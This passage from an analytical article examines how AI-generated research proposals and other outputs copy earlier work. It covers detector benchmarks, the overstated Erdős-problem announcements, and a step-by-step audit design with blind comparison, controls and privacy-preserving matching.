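Si and colleagues' reviewers judged whether a proposal was new, feasible and interesting. The phrase "resonance graph" would not help a reviewer who had never read Lin's paper to find it, because the paper uses other terms. That reviewer would have to translate the proposal back into the field's usual vocabulary and search for that. A reviewer asked to find the source would need to do this search, but one asked for a novelty score can give it from memory, without naming any earlier work.

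This explanation is plausible, but the two studies do not isolate the effect of the question reviewers were asked. They used different reviewers, and only four of the 50 documents came from the first study. A cleaner test would assign the same documents at random to two groups of reviewers, one asked to rate novelty and the other to find a source.

Asking for a source can also create false positives, since people who expect copying may see more likeness. When peer reviewers raised this, Gupta and Pruthi compared the task to looking for bugs in software, where someone who presumes there are bugs will find more of them and others can then confirm them objectively. The comparison works only if the confirmation is objective. A programmer can run the code and watch it fail, but a source paper's author has to judge a resemblance after hearing that a machine may have plagiarized their work. These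 authors lowered more than half of the experts' scores, which is reassuring but also suggests that the first scores were too high.

One peer reviewer suggested adding proposals already known to be original, which would have served as negative controls. Gupta and Pruthi offered to print the two documents that had scored 1. Those two documents can't serve as controls, because the only evidence that they are original is that the same experts found no source.

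### Finding the source and recognising it

Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic detectors. They took 480 published papers and had GPT-4o turn each into a proposal that disguised its origin. Two language models then tried to detect the plagiarism under three conditions:

| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
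| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

GPT-4o probably did better without help because it had made the disguised versions itself. The first two rows show that both models were fairly good at comparing two documents but worse at finding the second one. If GPT-4o recognises a source it found by search as well as one it was given, its searches found the right paper about 77% of the time (68.5 / 89.0). On the same assumption, the figure for Claude is 58%.

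Two specialised tools did far worse. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, a search system with 45 million papers, caught none of the 36 disguised proposals the researchers gave them. By the rule of three, their true detection rates could be as high as about 8%. On the real documents with confirmed scores of 4 or 5, Turnitin again found nothing, and OpenScholar listed the source once. All of these tests contained only copies, so they can't measure false positives, and a program that called every proposal plagiarized would have scored 100%.

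The problem extends to published papers. Slashdot's *Journals Infiltrated With 'Copycat' Papers That Can Be Written By AI* describes a 2025 preprint that identified more than 400 copycat papers in 112 journals and showed that biomedical studies rewritten by AI could get past publishers' plagiarism checks.

### Did human authors face the same search?

The AI Scientist's developers reply that many of the overlaps are missing citations of a kind that human authors also leave out. Sakana AI, the company behind the system, lists inaccurate citations among the system's limitations and expects newer models to improve the papers. Giving human proposals to the same experts with the same instructions would, in principle, be an easy way to test whether human authors leave out similar citations. Si and colleagues' study included suitable proposals.

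Pruthi confirms in a set of lecture slides, *Detecting AI Slop in Research and Beyond*, that the experts searched only AI-generated work. As a substitute for searching human-written work, Gupta and Pruthi used a language model to extract complaints about plagiarism from old peer reviews of 990 papers submitted to four conferences in 2016 and 2017. About 33 of the papers (3.3%) drew a complaint that would rate a 4 or 5, with the share at each conference ranging from 0.8% to 6.3%.

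Gupta and Pruthi present this as evidence that people plagiarize much less than AI systems do, but it is weak evidence. The old reviewers were doing ordinary peer review, which they argue misses disguised borrowing. "Semantic Resonance" passed that kind of review too. The human rate under a determined search could be 3% or 20%. They add that even equal rates would be a problem, since AI makes such documents much easier to produce. That gives journals good reason to worry, but it does not show that an AI proposal is more likely to be borrowed than a human one.

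Other defenders argue that the study tested an outdated way of generating ideas. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026) compared five systems that work in several steps, for example by having one AI agent criticise another's draft. Six experts rated the results, and the two best systems averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty. But each system contributed only one proposal, and the experts again rated novelty without looking for sources. Saraogi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no similarity checks. A reviewer who didn't know Lin's paper could have given "Semantic Resonance" a high novelty score too.

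### Disguised papers in a 2026 test

Researchers have since focused on finding the source. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (2026) cites entries from several teams that tried to retrieve the sources of AI-generated plagiarism. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added a false-positive test, which Gupta and Pruthi's study lacked.

The test used 95 recent machine learning papers, each disguised in four ways, from a change of voice to a new theoretical starting point. At most 2% of the six-word sequences in a disguised version could also appear in the original. The controls were 400 AI-generated ideas that had no match in the earlier literature and that researchers later published, at least in part. A check that rejects one of these is probably wrong to do so. A second control removes the original paper from the collection and runs the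 check on the disguised version again, and if the check still rejects it, the original was not the reason.

Existing checks that caught more copies also tended to reject more of the later-published ideas. The researchers' own program, ClaimNov, splits a proposal into up to four claims and looks for papers that cover each one. It rates each match from 1 to 5, converts the rating to a number $e$ from 0 to 1, and combines the matches, best first, with weights that halve at every step:

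$$\text{coverage} = \frac{e_1 + \frac{1}{2}e_2 + \frac{1}{4}e_3 + \dots}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots}$$

If one paper covers a claim completely and nine others are unrelated, coverage is only about 0.5, even though an overseer needs only that one paper. ClaimNov avoids this problem by giving its final judge, a stronger language model, both the score and the individual matches.

ClaimNov detected 367 of the 380 disguised papers and identified the right source for 366. It also rejected 1.5% of the later-published ideas, so it was about 64 times as likely to flag a disguised paper as a later-published idea. If 24% of proposals were copies, about 95% of its flags would be correct. That share would fall to about 69% if only 3.3% were copies, which is the rate from the old peer reviews.

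These figures overstate how well detection would work for an overseer who has no idea where a text came from. The researchers had placed each original in a collection of at most 20 papers, so ClaimNov had to recognise the source but barely had to search for it. Searching millions of papers would miss more sources and turn up more accidental resemblances.

### Ten "unsolved" Erdős problems

In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that a model had solved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the solutions were already in print. Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, has catalogued them online since 2023 and marks each one as open or solved.

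The first announcement was accurate. On 12 October, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck praised GPT-5 for its literature search and reported that the model had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Mark Sellke of OpenAI then wrote of ten problems "listed as open". In a later post, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, called the ten problems "previously unsolved" and "open for decades", according to The Decoder.

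Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes him as saying that "open" on the site means only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". GPT-5 had found papers that he did not know. Weil deleted the post. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had passed off answers from the internet as its own. That seems unfair to GPT-5, which had supplied references. The mistake came from people who took "open" to mean that nobody had solved the problem.

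Bloom could correct the claim within days because he knew what his own label meant. Few fields have such a catalogue, and even this one had gaps. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke list all ten problems and note that mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that others had already solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the catalogue changed 111 problems from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, some years after they were solved.

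Later work gives an idea of how often this happens. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, describes a Google run on 700 problems from the catalogue that produced answers to 13. Eight of these answers were already in the literature and five seemed new. The survey also summarizes a public register of AI results on Erdős problems, which lists about 60 solutions that AI produced largely on its own and for which nobody has found comparable earlier work. For about 25 more, someone found such work only afterwards. Roughly three in ten of these apparently new solutions therefore had a precedent, and the share could rise as people keep looking.

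In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture, and published supporting remarks from mathematicians with the announcement. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* names Bloom as one of them.

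## An audit for outputs whose originals nobody on the team knows

A team that audits a model's outputs on every subject has no equivalent of Thomas Bloom and his catalogue of Erdős problems to consult. It can still find many copies by combining indexes, statistical tests and people who know particular works:

1. Fix the match rule, the prompts and the number of attempts before generating anything. Otherwise the team can look at the outputs and then pick the rule that gives the result it hoped for.
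2. Log every output, including those that match nothing. This guards against selection, as when GEMA showed the court one recording out of 352.
3. Search every available index. This catches copies of widely posted works that nobody on the team recognises.
4. Rank the remaining outputs by signs of memorization. This guards against recording "no match found" as "original".
5. Send the top candidates to people who may hold the reference. This catches copies of works that no index contains.
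6. Compare each candidate with its suspected source blind. This guards against seeing a likeness because one expects it.
7. Put negative controls through the same steps, mixed in with the real outputs. This shows how often the procedure accuses wrongly.
8. Give every finding a grade. This keeps readers from taking a suspicion for proof, or an empty search for a clean result.

### Before the first prompt

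An extraction test, as Cooper and colleagues define it, has five parts: the model, the way it picks tokens, the rule for choosing prompts, the score, and the rule that turns a score into a claim. Their limit on false positives holds only if the tester fixes all five before seeing the scores. An auditor who finds nothing with a 50-token rule and then tries 30 tokens has run two tests and should report both. The match rule should also list what does not count, such as quotations, licences and anything the prompt supplied.

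The number of attempts an audit needs depends on how rare a copy it should catch. By the rule of three, it needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage that the model produces once in 100 tries.

*Mimir*, an August 2026 paper on a small language model, reports an audit of this kind. The auditors used 1,000 ordinary prompts in Danish and English, plus targeted prompts that began with 50 tokens from a source, 500 for each of four categories of training data. They checked the outputs against about 141 million training documents. The ordinary prompts produced two matches of 50 tokens or more. The targeted prompts produced matches of that length involving 847 documents, and many of the longer matches in two categories were number sequences, formulas or code.

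The audit reports these results as shares of all the training documents, which makes them look smaller than they are. In one category, 271 of 1,794,829 documents (0.015%) had a long match, but even 500 outputs that each copied a different document would give only 0.028%. The published percentage also doesn't show what share of outputs contained a copy. That share may be well below half, because one output can match several documents. An audit should report how many outputs it generated and how many contained a match.

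### Searching, ranking and finding a reader

When an index returns a match, someone has to open the matching document and check that it is the original, since catalogues can be wrong. Outputs without a match go through the tests that need no original, such as comparing the model's perplexity with a second model's. Those tests rank the outputs, and the team should decide beforehand how far down the ranking it will go.

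The team should then show the top candidates to people who might recognize them. A passage about taxi regulation could go to newspapers that cover the subject, a song to a collecting society, and a research proposal to specialists in its method. The team should ask these readers to name a source, not to rate the text's originality. It is also worth asking the developer about every candidate.

### Checking a match without handing over the catalogue

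An auditor is unlikely to get a publisher's whole archive or a developer's training data. The simplest solution is for the auditor to send the candidates to the publisher or developer, which then searches its own files. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) proposes a similar arrangement for test questions, in which a developer and an outside party publish how much of a test appears in the training data without releasing the data.

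The auditor then depends on the holder's honesty. To check it, the auditor can add some passages known to be in the holder's files and others written for the audit. A developer that reports no match for the known passages has searched badly or is hiding something, and a publisher that claims the passages written for the audit is claiming too much.

Holders can also share hashed fingerprints. A hash of a whole work is useless here, because any small change produces a different hash. *Chronology of Multi-Agent Interactions for Provenance of Evolving Information* (2025) explains that perceptual hashes tolerate such changes but cannot guarantee that two different works get different fingerprints. For text, a holder can hash every overlapping run of, say, eight words. A 60-word passage contains 53 such runs, and changing one word in the middle alters eight of them while the other 45 still match.

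Hashing hides less than it seems to, because anyone who guesses a phrase can hash it and look for the result. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives a trillion three-word sequences, and a computer that tries a billion a second can hash them all in under 17 minutes. There are far too many eight-word sequences to try them all, but many are predictable. An attacker can also join overlapping sequences. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes an attack on a search index that recovers short word sequences and links them into approximate text.

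The evidence conflicts on how well image fingerprints conceal the original pictures. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) reports reconstructing approximate pictures from their fingerprints. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), which covers three of the same systems, concludes that the fingerprints protect privacy well enough. A cautious rights holder would treat sharing fingerprints as partial disclosure of the images.

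Private set intersection reveals less. *PyVertical* (2021) defines it as a technique that lets two parties find the items they both hold without revealing anything else. In one common version, each side turns its word sequences into numbers and raises them to a secret power, $a$ or $b$, in a number system where nobody can practically work out the exponent. The sides then exchange the results and apply their own secret power to what they receive. Since

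$$(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a,$$

a sequence $h$ that both sides hold ends up as the same number, and the rest stay unreadable. According to *A First Step Towards Content Protecting Plagiarism Detection* (2020), many plagiarism checks need only this, because they ask whether two documents have identical features. A dishonest party can still enter guesses among its own items, so a holder should limit how many items an auditor may submit.

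Some versions hide even the shared items and reveal only a result calculated from them, a distinction made in *DP-PSI* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2022). *EsPRESSo* (2011) lets two parties estimate how similar their documents are by comparing hashed trigrams, which are sequences of three characters or three words. It uses the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared trigrams by the number of different trigrams in the two documents combined. This works badly when the output is short and the book is long. A copied 60-word passage has 58 three-word trigrams, so if the book has 100,000, the score is about 0.0006. The auditor should instead measure the share of the output's trigrams that appear in the book, which in this case is 100%.

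The last option is a third party that both sides trust with their texts.

| Arrangement | What stays hidden | What can leak |
|---|---|---|
| The holder searches its own files | The catalogue | The auditor's candidates |
| The holder shares hashes | Text that nobody can guess | Guessable passages |
| Private set intersection | Items that do not match | Matches, and correct guesses |
| Trusted third party | Each side's texts from the other side | Everything, to the third party |

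A third party can check whether the catalogue entry is correct and can recognise a paraphrase or a borrowed method, which hashes of exact wording would miss. Under the other arrangements, the holder should disclose the one matching passage and its date so that reviewers can compare the texts themselves.

### Comparing blind

Fingerprint examiners face a similar problem when they compare a crime-scene mark with a suspect's print. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, recommends that they examine and document the mark before they see the print. Otherwise they may read features of the clear print into a blurred mark. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a police service that follows this order when searching its database. The service is also considering hiding the computer's match scores and shuffling the list of candidates, so that examiners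 don't default to the top result.

If the output is text, the reviewer should mark its distinctive phrases and write down what would count as a match before seeing the suspected source. The reviewer should never see an index's similarity score.

The suspected source can also appear in an evidence line-up, among items known not to match. Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* with 347 undergraduates and 105 forensic science students. Each participant judged eight fingerprint marks, half of which matched the suspect's print. Some participants saw only the suspect's print, and others saw it among three similar prints from people known to be innocent.

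| Judged a match to the suspect's print | Single print | Line-up |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, when it did not match | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| Undergraduates, when it did match | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| Forensic students, when it did not match | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| Forensic students, when it did match | 66.5% | 44.9% |

Among forensic students, the line-up raised the likelihood ratio of a match from 2.2 to 4.6, but it did not make participants more careful. When the suspect's print did not match, undergraduates who saw a line-up still declared some print a match 73% of the time. In most of those errors, they chose a print from someone known to be innocent, so the researchers could recognise the error.

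Line-ups also have drawbacks. Participants who used them missed more true matches, and their "no match" answers were less informative. Rath and colleagues had expected the feedback about errors to reduce overconfidence, but participants who used line-ups were more overconfident when they declared a match.

Students may not behave like professionals. In *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions*, 43 experienced examiners made few errors with or without line-ups. Line-ups led to fewer correct identifications and more inconclusive answers, but occasionally exposed an error that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

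The team could therefore use line-ups only for the matches it is about to report. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* found that using line-ups only to verify earlier decisions would also reduce wrong matches, at less expense. The other texts in the line-up must be close to the suspected source in subject, genre and period. If an output about taxi medallions appears beside one article on taxis and three on football, the reviewer will know which article the team suspects.

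Rath and colleagues also discuss an untested alternative, in which a go-between gives the examiner the real pair and a mock pair whose answer is known, without saying which is which. This avoids the extra difficulty of a line-up and still measures errors. Dror warns that people tend to overlook rare things. A reviewer who has seen 30 pairs in a row with no copying may miss the copy that comes next, so it would be useful to include known copies among the mock pairs.

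### Controls that resemble the outputs

The choice of controls can change the result. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) audited 61 images from a benchmark of pictures that Stable Diffusion had memorized. They compared these images with controls that were generated in the same way but that the model had not memorized, and limited the expected share of wrong findings to 5%. The test confirmed 36 of the 61. When they instead ranked each picture among random pictures, the test wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 controls, about a quarter. A prompt that describes a picture will produce something closer to that picture than to random ones, even if the model never memorized the picture.

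Scoring each picture by its closest output rather than its typical one raised the number confirmed from 36 to 46. Using the closest output is legitimate here because the researchers scored the controls the same way.

Auditors of text could easily make the random-picture mistake by using human writing as the control for the memorization ranking. A model assigns higher probability to its own outputs than to human prose, so the human texts would rarely rank high, and the false-positive rate would look far too low. Better controls are the same model's answers to similar prompts based on unpublished works, once someone has checked the highest-ranked answers for copying. Human texts can be used to test the blind comparison because it does not use the model's probabilities.

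### An invented example with 10,000 outputs

Suppose 20 of 10,000 outputs are copies. All the figures in this example are invented. An index finds 12 of the copies and returns no wrong matches. A statistical flag catches six of the other eight, along with about 200 outputs that are not copies. Blind comparison keeps 80% of the candidates that are copies and 1% of those that are not.

| Stage | Copies | Innocent outputs |
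|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 9,980 |
| Found by the index | 12 | 0 |
| Flagged among the rest | 6 | 200 |
| Kept by blind comparison | 4.8 | 2 |
| Reported in total | 16.8 | 2 |

On average, the audit reports about 17 copies, makes two wrong accusations and misses about three copies. The flag alone would have been right only 3% of the time.

Now suppose that the index finds more or fewer of the copies and that the other rates stay the same.

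| Copies in the index | Copies reported | Copies missed | Wrong accusations | Correct share of findings from outside the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 2 | 86% |
| 6 | 14.4 | 5.6 | 2 | 81% |
| 12 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 2 | 71% |
| 18 | 19.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 38% |

Index coverage has the largest effect on how many copies the audit misses. A drop of ten percentage points in coverage adds 0.8 missed copies, while the same drop in the success rate of either the flag or the comparison adds about 0.6. The flag's 75% success rate is also optimistic. If the flag caught nothing, the audit would miss every copy that the index did not contain.

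A better index also makes the remaining findings less trustworthy. With 18 copies in the index, only two are left among thousands of outputs that aren't copies. At that base rate, the flag and the comparison produce more wrong accusations than correct ones, so a team with an excellent index should be especially reluctant to accuse anyone over a flagged output.

The number of wrong accusations depends on how many non-copied outputs the flag catches and how often reviewers wrongly see a match, not on index coverage. If reviewers accepted 5% of the false candidates as matches instead of 1%, there would be ten wrong accusations. At 9.7%, the error rate of forensic students working with fingerprint line-ups, there would be 19, more than the number of copies found. That rate may not apply to texts, and the students had to reject deliberately similar prints, but a team should not assume a 1% error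 rate without measuring it. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to judge 300 known non-matches without an error to show that their rate is below 1%.

Real auditors would not know that there were 20 copies. They could estimate the flag's success rate by running it on the 12 copies from the index. If it caught nine, the estimate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 95%. This estimate is probably too high, because works in an index tend to be popular and so better memorized.

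The comparison rate also depends on the unstated assumption that someone has the reference. If the team found no one with the reference for half of the six flagged copies, it would report about 14 copies and miss nearly six.

### Grading the findings

The two routes in the example deserve different labels. Every finding from the index is correct, against 71% of those from the flag and the comparison. A single figure of 89% for the whole report would make the weaker findings look better than they are. An audit could use four grades:

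| Grade | What the team has |
|---|---|
| Established copy | The reference, and a match that controls almost never reach |
| Probable copy | The reference, but a shorter match or a possible common source |
| Unexplained | Signs of memorization, but no reference |
| No match found | A list of what the team searched and an estimate of its coverage |

An unexplained output is a reason to keep looking, but the report should not guess whose work was copied. The lowest grade does not rule out copying. Cooper and colleagues stress that a text that fails their test may still be memorized, since another prompt or score might reveal it. If the audit establishes that a text was copied, the report should say separately whether it came from the model's training or from a web search, and leave the question of infringement to lawyers.

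### What the EU code asks of providers

Providers of general-purpose AI models in the European Union can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. In Measure 1.4 of the code's copyright chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, alert users to the prohibition in the documentation. The measure applies whether a provider builds the model into its own product or supplies it to another company.

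Measure 1.4 sets no match length, error rate or testing method. According to COMMUNIA (2025), an association that promotes the public domain, the final version dropped an earlier draft's measure aimed at memorization in the model itself. A provider can therefore leave a memorized book in the weights and rely on a filter, so an audit of compliance should test the whole product as well as the model. Following the code does not establish compliance with copyright law.

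Measure 1.5 requires providers to give rights holders a contact point and to act on complaints that are sufficiently precise and substantiated. A songwriter can complain only after finding the copied song in an output or hearing about it from an auditor.

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to models for evaluation and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

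The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) announces a study of how technology can detect and prevent infringing outputs, to help put Measure 1.4 into practice. The Commission is also finishing a study of a possible registry in which rights holders would use content fingerprints to opt their works out of AI training. If auditors could also search such a registry, they could check outputs against some works that are missing from public indexes.
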